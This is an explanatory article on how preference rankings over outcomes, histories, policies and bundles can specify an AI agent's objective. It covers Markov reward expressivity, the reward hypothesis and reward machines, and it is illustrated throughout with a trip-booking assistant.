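# Specifying an AI agent's objective with preference rankings: what rankings of outcomes and bundles can capture

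## What a preference ranking tells an agent

A preference ranking orders options from better to worse, possibly with ties. Economists and philosophers use these rankings to describe what a person wants. AI researchers also use them to specify the objective of an artificial agent, a program that chooses its own actions to pursue a goal. The options may be outcomes, whole courses of events, or bundles of features. A ranking records only their order, so it is the same whether someone strongly or only slightly prefers the mountains to the beach.

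The more traditional way to specify an objective is with numbers. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error, the designer writes a reward function that assigns a number to each step, and the agent tries to maximise the total over time. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, observes that economists put much of their effort into inferring objectives from data, while engineers typically take the objective as given and ask how to compute good behaviour. Taking the objective as given works for chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning, but it works badly when nobody can put what they want into numbers.

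### Why designers ask for comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that a reward function for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg would have to be a formula over a robot's sensor readings. A designer can write a simple formula that roughly fits, but the robot may then score well without doing what anyone wanted. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) says that engineers usually adjust the numbers by trial and error, because the behaviour is so sensitive to mistakes in them. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips and asked which was better, which took three to five seconds to answer. About an hour of these comparisons taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which people recognise at once but would struggle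 to define in terms of joint angles and velocities.

A careful written description of an objective is not always a good substitute for preference rankings. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) gave a language model a detailed description of an objective for a simulated insulin-dosing task and had it write the reward function directly. They also had a language model use the same description to judge repeatedly which of two imagined courses of treatment was better, and used an algorithm to fit a reward function to the answers. They then ranked 500 simulated courses of events by each of these reward functions and by the true one, and measured the agreement on a scale where 1 means an identical order. When the true objective put health risks first, the directly written reward function scored 0.21 and the one fitted to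 comparisons scored 0.84.

Comparisons did better in most of the tests, which also covered pandemic rules and highway traffic. They had no advantage when the objective was to maximise the cars' average speed, which is easy to write down. No human answered any of the questions. The comparison method also began with a separate step that picked which features to measure, so the form of the question may not explain the whole gap.

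Evidence from human judges is similar. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce work on 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers judged the work both by scoring it against a rubric, a list of criteria with points attached, and by comparing pieces two at a time. The comparisons recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, where 1 is perfect agreement. The rubric scores reached only 0.150 and took more than twice as long. The researchers created the quality differences through their prompts, so the result concerns how well each method detects a known difference. Unlike comparisons, rubrics also let a reader check afterwards which criterion a piece of work lost points on.

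### A trip-booking assistant

An assistant that books trips might choose among packages with three features: the flight is direct or has one stop, the ticket is refundable or non-refundable, and the hotel is central or at the airport. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 packages. The traveller gets each package as a whole, and economists call such a combination a bundle.

Researchers already test agents on fuller versions of this job. In *AcCoRD* (2026), agents book flights and hotels for simulated travellers who develop some of their preferences only after seeing the options. For example, a traveller may start to care about meals on learning that one of the flights serves them. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) describes a request for a three-day trip for two from Newark to Savannah on a budget of $1,400. One of the agent's three starting conditions is that the chosen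 restaurants list at most two cuisines on average. The simulated user cares most about meal cost and little about the number of cuisines, and would accept more cuisines if the meals were cheap. The request doesn't reveal this, so an agent that treats the condition as fixed will throw out plans the user would have liked better.

A history, or trajectory, is the sequence of situations and actions the assistant goes through. For example, it might search, find two direct flights, ask the traveller a question, wait overnight and book. A policy is a rule that determines what the assistant does in each situation, such as booking at once whenever only one refundable seat remains. A reward function for this job might give 20 for booking a direct flight and −1 for each question the assistant asks the traveller, so a history with a direct flight and three questions totals 17. A lottery is an option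 that yields different outcomes with stated probabilities, such as a standby ticket with a 70 per cent chance of the direct flight and a 30 per cent chance of the flight with a stop.

### Completeness and transitivity

The assistant has to combine the traveller's answers into a ranking before it can act on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) starts from a single relation, "at least as preferable as". If A is at least as preferable as B, but B is not at least as preferable as A, the person prefers A. If each is at least as preferable as the other, the person is indifferent between them.

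A ranking is complete if this relation holds in at least one direction between every two options, so that the person either prefers one or ties them. For the eight packages, that means 28 pairs with no blanks. A blank is different from a tie. Christiano and colleagues let raters answer that two clips were equally good or that they could not compare them, then kept the ties as data and discarded the pairs that raters could not compare. The traveller may leave a blank because they have not yet thought about the pair, or because the options are incomparable, meaning that neither is preferred and they are not equally good.

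A ranking is transitive if, whenever A is at least as preferable as B and B is at least as preferable as C, A is also at least as preferable as C. Sensible people can violate this condition. Suppose a traveller is choosing among three packages, each with one attractive feature: A has a direct flight, B a refundable ticket and C a central hotel. The traveller picks A over B because they dislike changing planes, and B over C because their plans may change. But when comparing A with C, they focus on the hotel's location and pick C.

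These answers form a cycle, so no package is best. An assistant that followed them could also lose the traveller money. If the traveller will pay a $10 fee for each move to a preferred package, the assistant can rebook from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, leaving the traveller with the original package and $30 less. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and it is the most familiar argument for requiring transitivity.

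### Ordinal and cardinal utility

If a ranking of finitely many options is complete and transitive, the options can be numbered so that better ones get higher numbers and tied ones get equal numbers. The chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* explains this with a shopper named Jill, who writes her options on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and ties on the same row. Every option has a row because her ranking is complete, and only one row because it is transitive. Jill can then give the rows any numbers that increase towards the top of the page.

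We can also assign numbers directly by giving each package the number of packages it is at least as good as, counting itself. With eight packages and no ties, the best gets 8 and the worst gets 1. This works because preferences are transitive. If the traveller prefers A to B, then A is at least as good as every package that B is at least as good as. A's count also includes A itself, which B's does not, so A's number is larger.

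The converse also holds. Any two numbers can be compared, and a list of numbers can't form a cycle in which each is larger than the next, so no assignment of numbers can reproduce a ranking that leaves a pair unordered or contains a cycle. Dean (2015), in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, proves that some incomplete rankings can still be given numbers that match every stated preference. But nobody can recover the ranking from those numbers, because one option may have a higher number than another even though the ranking leaves the two unordered. Dean also warns that even a complete ranking without cycles may have no numerical representation when there are infinitely many options.

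Such numbers are called ordinal utilities, and only their order matters. Any increasing transformation, which keeps larger numbers larger and equal numbers equal, gives numbers that represent the ranking just as well. The table shows two different sets of scores for three packages, then the first set with every score doubled and 5 added.

| Package | First scores | Second scores | First scores × 2 + 5 |
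|---|---|---|---|
| Direct flight, refundable, central hotel | 10 | 10 | 25 |
| One stop, refundable, central hotel | 6 | 2 | 17 |
| One stop, non-refundable, airport hotel | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The three columns express the same ranking when read as ordinal utilities, but they differ if the sizes of the gaps matter. In the first column, the middle package is closer to the best one, so giving up the direct flight is a moderate loss. In the second column, that loss is eight of the ten points.

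In a cardinal utility, such differences do carry information. If u is a cardinal utility for some person, another set of numbers u′ has the same content only when u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero. Only the unit and the zero point can be chosen freely, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. The last column of the table therefore carries the same information as the first. The second column does not, because a formula that keeps 10 at 10 and 0 at 0 must have a = 1 and b = 0, which would leave the 6 unchanged.

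The standard way to get this extra information is to use lotteries. The traveller states what chance of the best package, with the worst package as the alternative, would make a gamble as good as the middle package. The answer is 60 per cent under the first scores and 20 per cent under the second. This method assumes that people value a gamble at the average value of its prizes, weighted by their chances, an assumption that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived from a set of axioms in the 1940s.

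*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the missing information matters in practice. Fifteen experts, five for each type of painting, judged 150 Chinese paintings by rating them from 1 to 5 and by comparing them in pairs. The experts agreed more in their comparisons than in their ratings (0.795 versus 0.697 on a measure that runs from 0 to 1). But the comparisons alone did not fix a scale. The researchers converted them into scores by two methods, one of them a variant of the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one option to another depends on the difference between their scores. The two sets of scores differed by 0.282 points on average. When the researchers tied both methods to a few paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on, the difference fell to 0.157.

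The same caution applies to a learning agent's rewards. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of 7 means nothing apart from the preferences over behaviour that it helps to express. They add that a preference relation alone does not determine a reward function, since the designer must still decide how rewards combine over time.

### Choosing from a ranked list

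If the traveller has ranked all eight packages and the assistant knows exactly what each booking will deliver, the assistant doesn't need utilities to choose. It rules out the packages that are sold out or too expensive and books the highest-ranked one left. An assistant that does use utilities will make the same booking whichever column of the table it uses, because the columns are increasing transformations of one another and so give the same available package the highest utility.

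The assistant often doesn't need the full ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) points out that a person who knows which of five objects is best has no need to rank the other four. The assistant needs the lower places only because the traveller's favourite may be sold out. But the descriptions of the options must include everything the traveller cares about. Someone who likes an airport hotel before a dawn flight and hates it otherwise cannot give "airport hotel" a single place in the ranking, so the descriptions must also include departure times.

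There are four situations in which the assistant needs more than this.

An agent booking a trip may have to choose among bundles that the traveller never ranked. Most people find it easier to rank single features than whole bundles, so a traveller may report only that direct beats one stop, refundable beats non-refundable and central beats airport. From these answers, the agent can't tell whether the traveller would prefer a direct flight on a non-refundable ticket or a refundable ticket with a stop. Even a plain statement of preference can be ambiguous when a person could have both items. Someone who prefers a dog to a cat may want a dog instead of a cat, or may already have a cat and want a dog too.

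When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking alone may not determine what the assistant should choose. Suppose the assistant can either secure the middle package in the table or take a standby deal with equal chances of the best and the worst. The standby deal averages 5 under both sets of scores, which rank the packages the same way. The middle package scores 6 in the first set, so the assistant should decline the deal. It scores only 2 in the second, so the assistant should accept.

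The assistant may also need one policy for many situations. For example, it might have to either always pay extra for refundable tickets or never do so. The traveller gets a better package from the first rule on work trips and from the second on holidays. A separate ranking for each kind of trip does not show which improvement is larger. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) argues for collecting strength of preference directly, and reports a trial in which labellers stated how much they would pay for the option they preferred. The labellers informally reported that each answer took only 6 to 10 per cent longer.

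Finally, the assistant may be booking for more than one person. Two travellers who must share a package may rank the eight packages in opposite orders, and their rankings do not show who would be more disappointed. Cardinal utilities do not show this either, since each person's numbers have their own unit and zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two people who both rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and who would accept the same gambles among the three. One of them may be delighted to go to Cardiff, while the other merely finds it the least bad of the three.

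## Choosing whether to rank outcomes, histories or policies

The designer first decides what to rank. For the trip-booking assistant, the items could be outcomes, such as the eight packages; histories, which include everything the assistant did along the way; or policies, the rules by which it acts.

There are fewer outcomes to rank than histories or policies, but a ranking of outcomes ignores how the assistant reached them. In a ranking of travel packages, a booking made after one question is no better than the same booking made after nine questions and a week's wait. A traveller who dislikes being pestered needs to rank histories, and there are far more histories than outcomes. If the assistant can search, ask or wait at each of six steps before it books, there are 3^6 = 729 possible sequences of actions, before counting the different results each search might return.

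A ranking of policies can cover how the assistant's choices in different situations fit together, but it is hard to write. With ten situations and three possible actions in each, there are 3^10 = 59,049 policies, and the designer has to work out what each would lead to. Combining two good policies can also produce a bad one. Abel and Ho imagine a rat that in one case wants a large piece of cheese and a small blue piece to one side of its path, and in another wants the large piece and a small pink piece. Averaging the best routes for the two cases could take the rat straight to the large piece, missing both small ones. If the rat combines the two goals first and then plans a route, it gets all three pieces.

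### From a ranking to a reward function

Most reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward function, so it matters whether the designer can turn the ranking into one. The standard kind is a Markov reward function, which depends only on the current situation and action (and sometimes on the next situation). Algorithms usually also multiply a reward that arrives t steps later by γ^t, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A policy's value is the average total discounted reward it collects from the starting situation.

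A ranking of outcomes is easy to translate into rewards if the assistant's final situation shows which package it booked. The designer gives a larger reward for booking a better package and no reward for other steps. Discounting can still make timing affect the assistant's choice, even though the designer ranked only outcomes. Suppose the best package earns 10, the second-best earns 9 and γ is 0.95. If the best package takes three more steps to find, it is worth only 10 × 0.95³ ≈ 8.57 now, so the assistant takes the second-best one. Setting γ to 1 or widening the gap between the rewards enough prevents this.

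Ranking histories or policies raises more serious problems than ranking outcomes. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who can convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, only through rewards. They consider three forms the task might take and ask whether Alice can always find a Markov reward function for it.

In the simplest form, Alice divides all policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, where each policy picks one fixed action for each situation. A reward function expresses her task if every acceptable policy has a higher value than every unacceptable one. In the stricter version that Abel and colleagues treat as standard, the acceptable policies must also have equal value.

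Alice might instead have a partial ordering of policies. She can name some excellent policies, some good ones and some to avoid, and say nothing about the rest. The policies' values must then agree with every comparison she has made.

The last form is a partial ordering of histories of a fixed length, and ranking those histories by discounted total reward must agree with the designer's comparisons. One of the paper's examples is to reach a goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a subgoal in under twenty.

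Orderings let Alice distinguish degrees of failure. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid that contains a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" identifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish walking straight into the fire from standing still at the start.

Their main theorem is that for each of the three forms, there is some environment and some task that no Markov reward function expresses. Abel and Ho later overstate the result for sets of acceptable policies, as if it held in every finite environment. In an environment with only one situation, Alice can express any set of acceptable actions by giving a reward of 1 to each action in the set and 0 to the others.

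### The smallest task that fails

A failure can occur with just two situations and two actions. Suppose the assistant books an outbound flight and then a return flight, each with airline 1 or airline 2. The traveller wants the same airline both ways, so that a single company has to sort things out if a flight is cancelled, but doesn't mind which. Whichever airline the assistant books for the outbound flight, it then faces the return choice, and the return situation looks the same in either case.

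Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for booking each airline outbound, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for booking each one for the return. Write V(12) for the value of flying out with airline 1 and back with airline 2. The four policies then have these values:

V(11) = a₁ + γb₁

V(22) = a₂ + γb₂

V(12) = a₁ + γb₂

V(21) = a₂ + γb₁

Adding the first two gives a₁ + a₂ + γ(b₁ + b₂), and adding the last two gives the same thing. So whatever rewards the designer picks,

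V(11) + V(22) = V(12) + V(21).

If both acceptable policies, 11 and 22, scored higher than both unacceptable ones, the left side would have to be larger than the right, so no Markov reward function can express the task. For example, if γ is 1 and each booking with airline 1 earns 10, while airline 2 earns nothing, policy 11 scores 20 and the two mixed policies score 10. Policy 22 scores 0, although the traveller would be just as happy with it as with 11. If each booking with airline 2 also earns 10, all four policies score 20.

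The argument also holds for more than two steps. If the two situations alternate forever, or come up at random, each reward is weighted in proportion to how often its situation arises. The choice of airline doesn't affect these weights, so they are the same for all four policies and the sums still match. The proof in Abel and colleagues uses the opposite task, in which the agent must take a different action in each situation. The same argument applies to rankings of histories, using the totals along the four possible histories instead of the four policy values.

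The equation also explains why the stricter and looser versions of the first form differ. Suppose airline 2 is a budget carrier and the traveller will accept anything except flying with it both ways. With γ at 1, a reward of 1 for each booking with airline 1 gives the policies values of 2, 1, 1 and 0, so all three acceptable policies have higher values than the unacceptable one. But the three acceptable policies can't also tie, because if three of the values in the equation are equal, the fourth must equal them too.

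Abel and colleagues give a larger example in which an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. Four policies do this, and no Markov reward function ranks exactly those four highest.

They also describe a different kind of failure. An assistant that always books at once never reaches the page where it could join a waiting list. The designer may still care what it would do on that page, but two policies that differ only in what they do there receive identical rewards.

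### Checking whether a reward function exists

Designers can check for these failures without trial and error by using a method from Abel and colleagues. Given a complete description of the environment and the task, the method either returns a suitable Markov reward function or reports that none exists.

For a set of acceptable policies, the method first lists the fringe, which is the set of unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in exactly one situation. For each of these acceptable and fringe policies, it calculates how often the agent would take each action in each situation, with later visits discounted. A policy's value is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the corresponding unknown reward. The method requires all acceptable policies to have the same value and to exceed the value of each fringe policy by at least a margin ε. These requirements are linear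 in the rewards, so standard software can find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If the largest possible ε is zero, no reward function expresses the task.

In the airline example, the acceptable policies are 11 and 22, and the fringe is 12 and 21. If both acceptable policies have value v, each mixed policy can be worth at most v − ε, so the two mixed policies together are worth at most 2v − 2ε. But their total must be 2v by the equation above, so ε cannot be positive.

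Checking the fringe is enough because an agent can improve any policy that isn't optimal by changing its action in one situation at a time. A series of improvements from an unacceptable policy to the best one has to pass through the fringe, so if every acceptable policy beats the fringe, it also beats everything further out. This leaves far fewer policies to check. With ten situations and three actions, there are 59,049 policies, but each has only 20 neighbours that differ from it in one situation, so two acceptable policies have a fringe of at most 40.

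Designers can use the same fact as a quick test. If a task is expressible, they can get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one situation at a time, without passing through an unacceptable policy. The airline task fails because going from 11 to 22 means passing through 12 or 21, which are both unacceptable. The test doesn't depend on the discount factor or on where each action leads, so changing either can't make the task expressible.

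The method runs in polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the input, but a full ranking of policies can be enormous. It also works only if rewards can be any numbers. If the designer must choose them from a fixed set, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning that an efficient general method for solving it would also solve a large class of notoriously difficult problems.

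The designer also has to know the environment. Abel and colleagues describe an agent that can be in place A or place B and must press button 1 in A and button 2 in B. In one environment, button 1 means "stay" and button 2 means "switch", so an agent doing the task ends up in A and stays there. In the other environment the buttons are swapped, and the agent ends up in B. A reward for being in the right place works in either environment alone, but no reward based only on the agent's place works in both.

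To find out how common failures are, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments. Their standard environment had four situations, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen effects for each action. In the standard task, two of the 3^4 = 81 possible policies were acceptable. They varied six features of the environment or task, drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, and ran the method on each set.

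In nearly every setting, some of the tasks were inexpressible. Fewer were expressible when there were more acceptable policies or when these policies differed more from one another. Many inexpressible tasks became expressible under the looser version of the requirement. Abel and colleagues caution that these trends may not hold in other environments. The results show that failures are not limited to a few specially built puzzles, but they can't be used to estimate how often a real task would fail, because designers don't pick their tasks at random.

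A second experiment tested whether an agent could learn from a reward function built this way. In the grid with the goal and the fire, the agent slipped sideways on 35 per cent of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, they moved at right angles to the direct route and relied on a slip to make progress. Across 50 runs of 250 ten-step episodes, agents trained on the constructed reward quickly learned an acceptable policy. Agents trained on the usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, learned more slowly and ended slightly short of fully matching one. The usual reward encourages a somewhat different policy, so this result doesn't make it worse. The constructed reward also had an advantage because the designer had already worked out which policies were acceptable.

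### When a ranking of histories fits a Markov reward

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, raise a related objection to starting from policies. If the designer has already worked out how the agent should behave, the agent has little left to do except carry out the instructions. Bowling and colleagues start from histories instead, and ask when the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds. The hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward signal.

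Since the agent's actions may have uncertain effects, the ranking has to cover lotteries whose prizes are histories. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward function can represent such a ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. The fifth, which they call temporal γ-indifference, is new. They also wrote the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

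The fifth condition concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different continuations. Let u be the utility that the first four axioms provide, t a single step, and A and B two possible continuations. The condition amounts to

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and depends only on the step t. An opening step may shrink the differences between what comes afterwards, but it must shrink them all by the same factor and can never reverse them.

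Suppose a direct flight is worth 20 to a traveller, a flight with a stop is worth 12, and an overnight wait subtracts 3. The traveller must choose between two coin tosses. In the first, heads means waiting overnight for the direct flight, and tails means getting the flight with a stop at once. In the second, heads means waiting overnight for the flight with a stop, and tails means getting the direct flight at once. Each toss gives an even chance of either flight and an even chance of a wait, and each is worth 14.5 on average. When γ is 1, the condition requires the traveller to be indifferent between them. A traveller who minds the wait more when it is for the worse flight would prefer the first toss and so violate the condition.

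The traveller who wants the same airline both ways violates the condition more severely. After flying out with airline 1, they prefer to return with airline 1, so the formula must give that return flight the higher utility on its own. After flying out with airline 2, they prefer to return with airline 2, so the formula must give that return flight the higher utility instead. Both can't be true, and no discount helps because γ(t) is never negative. Bowling and colleagues trace the two-situation failure in the 2021 paper to this condition. Their framework rules out the waiting-list example earlier, because it treats policies as equally good if they produce the same histories.

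The theorem allows the discount to differ from step to step, whereas most algorithms use one constant discount. A ranking can therefore meet all five conditions and still not suit a standard algorithm. Bowling and colleagues show how to find a step's discount by comparing the utility of taking the step once with that of taking it twice in a row. If one question lowers the traveller's utility by 1 and two in a row lower it by 1.9, the second question counts for 0.9 of the first, so γ for that step is 0.9.

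If a ranking meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, a reward function still exists, but the reward for a step has to depend on earlier steps. It is the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. Booking airline 1 for the return could then earn a reward of 10 after an outbound flight with airline 1 and nothing after one with airline 2. In general, calculating these rewards requires the complete history.

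### More expressive ways to state an objective

Researchers have proposed many alternatives to Markov rewards. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 methods of specifying objectives, including Markov rewards. They count one method as at least as expressive as another if, in every environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 17 × 17 = 289 ordered pairs of methods.

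The table lists one sequence of methods from their results, from least to most expressive. Each method can express everything the methods above it can, and the examples apply the proofs to the booking assistant.

| How the designer states the objective | Example that the methods above it cannot express |
|---|---|
| Markov reward | (starting point) |
| Reward machine, which adds a limited memory | Use the same airline both ways |
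| A number for each whole history | Never reveal the passport number, with all policies that eventually reveal it tied |
| A number for each lottery over histories | Reach at least a 50 per cent chance of a direct flight, with no credit for more |
| A number for each policy | Care about choices in situations that never arise |
| A direct ranking of policies | Put one average strictly before another, with no trade-off |

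Suppose the assistant in the passport example runs forever and has a small chance of revealing the number each day. However small that chance is, the assistant will almost certainly reveal the number eventually, so a designer may want to rank all such policies equally, below one that never reveals it. Discounted rewards can't produce this ranking, even with a reward machine. As the daily chance shrinks towards zero, the policy's value approaches that of the policy that never reveals the number, so the risky policies can't all have the same lower value.

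Linear temporal logic and average reward can each express objectives that the other can't. Linear temporal logic states the objective as a formula that each history either satisfies or violates, such as "every outbound booking is followed by a return booking". It can express the airline task, but it can't put three policies in strict order when nothing is random, because each policy then either satisfies the formula or violates it. Average reward, which is the reward per step over an unlimited future, can express the passport example. But it isn't affected by differences confined to the first few steps, so it would be useless for an assistant that books one trip and then stays idle.

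A more expressive method is not always worth using. When only finitely many histories are possible, any ranking of lotteries that can't be expressed by assigning a number to each whole history must violate independence or continuity. Subramani and colleagues point out that a designer who accepts those axioms may gain little from the later rows of the table. They suspect that nobody can optimise the most expressive methods efficiently in general, although they didn't study this. They also considered only policies that choose actions based only on the current situation, and some of their results change when policies can use memory.

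Abel and Ho hold that rewards have no meaning apart from the preferences they express. On this view, a reward function is a notation for a ranking of policies. Whether a Markov reward can express a task is then a question about what the notation can express, and two different reward functions can express the same ranking.

One of their examples is a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and sets an intermediate goal of beating the previous day's time. Unless the runner also counts getting slower as a loss, the best plan is to slow down and speed up repeatedly to collect the reward for improving. With the right penalty, the intermediate goal encourages the runner without changing which behaviour is best.

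Notations with the same meaning may also differ in how easy they are to use. Markov rewards suit dynamic programming, a family of methods that find the best action in each situation from the values of the situations that can follow. Abel and Ho describe strict priorities among goals as more expressive than Markov rewards, but say they do not support these methods.

### Adding memory

Designers can recover many of the lost tasks without giving up the standard algorithms by adding the relevant part of the history to the description of the current situation. The reward then depends only on the present. *Rewarding Behaviors*, a paper from the 1990s, gives an algorithm that automatically converts a decision problem with history-dependent rewards into an equivalent one with Markov rewards. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2022) returned to the problem in *Expressing Non-Markov Reward to a Markov Agent*,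 and Bowling and colleagues say that this work resolves the two-situation failure by constructing extra states.

In the airline example, the designer splits the return situation in two, one for each outbound airline. The assistant now faces three situations instead of two, and the designer can give it 1 for a return booking that matches the outbound airline and 0 for one that doesn't. The assistant can also follow rules it couldn't follow before, such as booking whichever outbound flight is cheaper and then matching the airline on the way back.

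Reward machines do this systematically. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a device that moves between a finite number of internal states as events occur and can reward the same action differently in different states. Subramani and colleagues built one for the mirror image of the airline task. In an example from *Neural Reward Machines* (2024), an agent on a grid sees only an image of its current position. The image shows which item the agent has reached but not which ones it visited earlier, so the machine's state provides the memory of earlier visits.

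A reward machine can track only what its finite set of states can distinguish. It can record whether the traveller has approved a price, or count up to five questions. But it can't keep an exact count that may grow without limit, such as how many more seats an assistant that runs forever has reserved than released.

The larger problem with ranking histories is the number of situations the agent has to learn about. Abel and colleagues set history-based rewards aside in 2021 partly because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. If five things can happen at each step, there are about 95 trillion histories of twenty steps. *HIRL* (2016), a paper on teaching agents long tasks, makes the problem manageable by recording only whether the agent has reached each of k subgoals. Even this record can multiply the number of situations by 2^k, which is 1,024 for ten subgoals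 and over a million for twenty.

The designer also has to know what the agent should remember. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone has asked for it and not yet received it. If the robot's description of its situation leaves out earlier requests, the same delivery sometimes earns a reward and sometimes doesn't, and a robot that ignores this will behave suboptimally. Earlier conversion methods avoided the problem by assuming complete knowledge of the environment and the rewards. The paper's algorithms let the agent learn from experience which facts about the past to add to its description.

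## What a ranking of single items says about bundles

Outcomes are easier to rank than histories or policies, but there can still be many of them when each outcome is a bundle. With ten two-way features instead of three, the trip-booking assistant would have 2^10 = 1,024 possible packages instead of eight. Ranking ten features is far less work than ranking 1,024 packages, so a designer may hope to ask only for a ranking of the features and derive the ranking of packages from it.

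One way to do this is to start from a basic package, with a one-stop flight, a non-refundable ticket and an airport hotel, and describe every other package by its upgrades. The basic package is then the empty bundle, and a package with a direct flight, a refundable ticket and an airport hotel is the bundle {direct flight, refundable ticket}.

### Dominance between bundles

Suppose the assistant can also book free breakfast. The traveller wants each of the four upgrades, and ranks a direct flight (a) first, then a refundable ticket (b), a central hotel (c) and breakfast (d). The assistant can conclude that {a, b} is better than {c, d}, because a is better than c and b is better than d. One bundle dominates another if each item in the worse bundle can be paired with its own item in the better one that is either the same or ranks higher. Any items left over in the better bundle make it better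 still.

Dominance doesn't determine the order of {a, d} and {b, c}, because a is better than both b and c, while d is worse than both. Suppose a bundle is worth the sum of its items' values. If a, b, c and d have values of 10, 6, 5 and 2, then {a, d} is worth 12 and {b, c} is worth 11. Raising b's value to 8 leaves the four items in the same order, but {b, c} is then worth 13, which is more than {a, d}.

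*Flippable Pairs and Subset Comparisons in Comparative Probability Orderings* (Christian, Conder and Slinko) lists all 14 rankings of bundles that item values can produce when four items have a fixed order and no two bundles tie. {a, d} ranks above {b, c} in nine of them and below it in five. This doesn't show that a traveller is more likely to prefer {a, d}, because the 14 rankings may not be equally common among travellers.

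The number of possible rankings grows very quickly with the number of items. The last column of the table comes from *Number of comparative probability orderings on all subsets of n elements*, an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The middle columns count only comparisons between non-empty bundles with no item in common, because a shared item doesn't affect a comparison when a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values.

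| Items | Bundles | Comparisons | Left open by dominance | Possible rankings of bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 90 | 26 | 516 |
| 6 | 64 | 301 | 98 | 124,187 |

With the original three upgrades, the item ranking determines the order of 27 of the 28 pairs of packages if values add up. The assistant only has to ask whether a direct flight alone is better than a refundable ticket and a central hotel together. With six upgrades, the ranking leaves 98 comparisons open, although some answers settle others. If the traveller gives strict priority to higher-ranked upgrades, so that each one outweighs all the lower-ranked ones combined, the ranking settles every comparison.

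When bundles differ in size, dominance also depends on the traveller wanting every item. A ranking of items doesn't show whether they do, because someone can prefer a hotel gym to a hotel casino and want neither. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) gives the example of choosing a committee of variable size. Someone who thinks x is a good candidate and y a bad one would rather have x alone than both. The designer can find out which items the traveller wants by asking them to include "no upgrade" in the ranking.

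### Complements and substitutes

Dominance compares bundles by pairing off their items, so it assumes that an item's contribution doesn't depend on the rest of the bundle. This is false for complements, which are worth more together than the sum of their separate values, and for substitutes, which are worth less. A refundable ticket and a hotel with free cancellation are complements for a traveller whose meeting may be called off, because if only one can be cancelled, the money spent on the other is lost. A central hotel and a rental car are substitutes for someone who mainly wants to reach the sights easily.

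Suppose a traveller values a refundable ticket at 6, breakfast at 3 and free hotel cancellation at 2, each on its own. Adding these values gives 9 for the ticket with breakfast and 8 for the ticket with hotel cancellation. But the traveller prefers the ticket with hotel cancellation, because it lets them call off the whole trip. No other choice of item values would make the sums match all of the traveller's preferences, because breakfast would need a higher value than hotel cancellation to rank above it alone, and a lower value to rank below it when each is combined with the ticket.

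Substitutes lead to the same contradiction. The traveller may prefer a rental car to breakfast, but reverse that preference once they have a central hotel.

When items are complements, even a dominated bundle can be the better one. The traveller may rank the refundable ticket and free hotel cancellation third and fourth, yet prefer that pair to the top two items together. A designer can't detect this from the item ranking alone, so it helps to ask the traveller separately which items they want together.

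Some interactions between items don't change how bundles rank. Suppose three items have values of 1, 2 and 4, and a person's satisfaction with a bundle is the square of its total value. The first two items give satisfaction of 1 and 4 separately but 9 together, which is more than their sum of 5, so they look like complements. But squaring doesn't change which total is larger, so adding up the item values still ranks every bundle correctly. An assistant that only has to pick the best available bundle can ignore this kind of interaction.

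When an interaction changes the order, the designer can add numbers for combinations. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, start with a model in which each item adds a fixed amount to a consumer's utility, then add interaction terms for complements and substitutes. Five items have ten pairs, so covering every pair takes 15 numbers instead of five. Covering larger combinations as well takes 31, the same as giving each non-empty bundle its own number. Conditional preference networks record, without numbers, how the preferred version of one feature depends on another.

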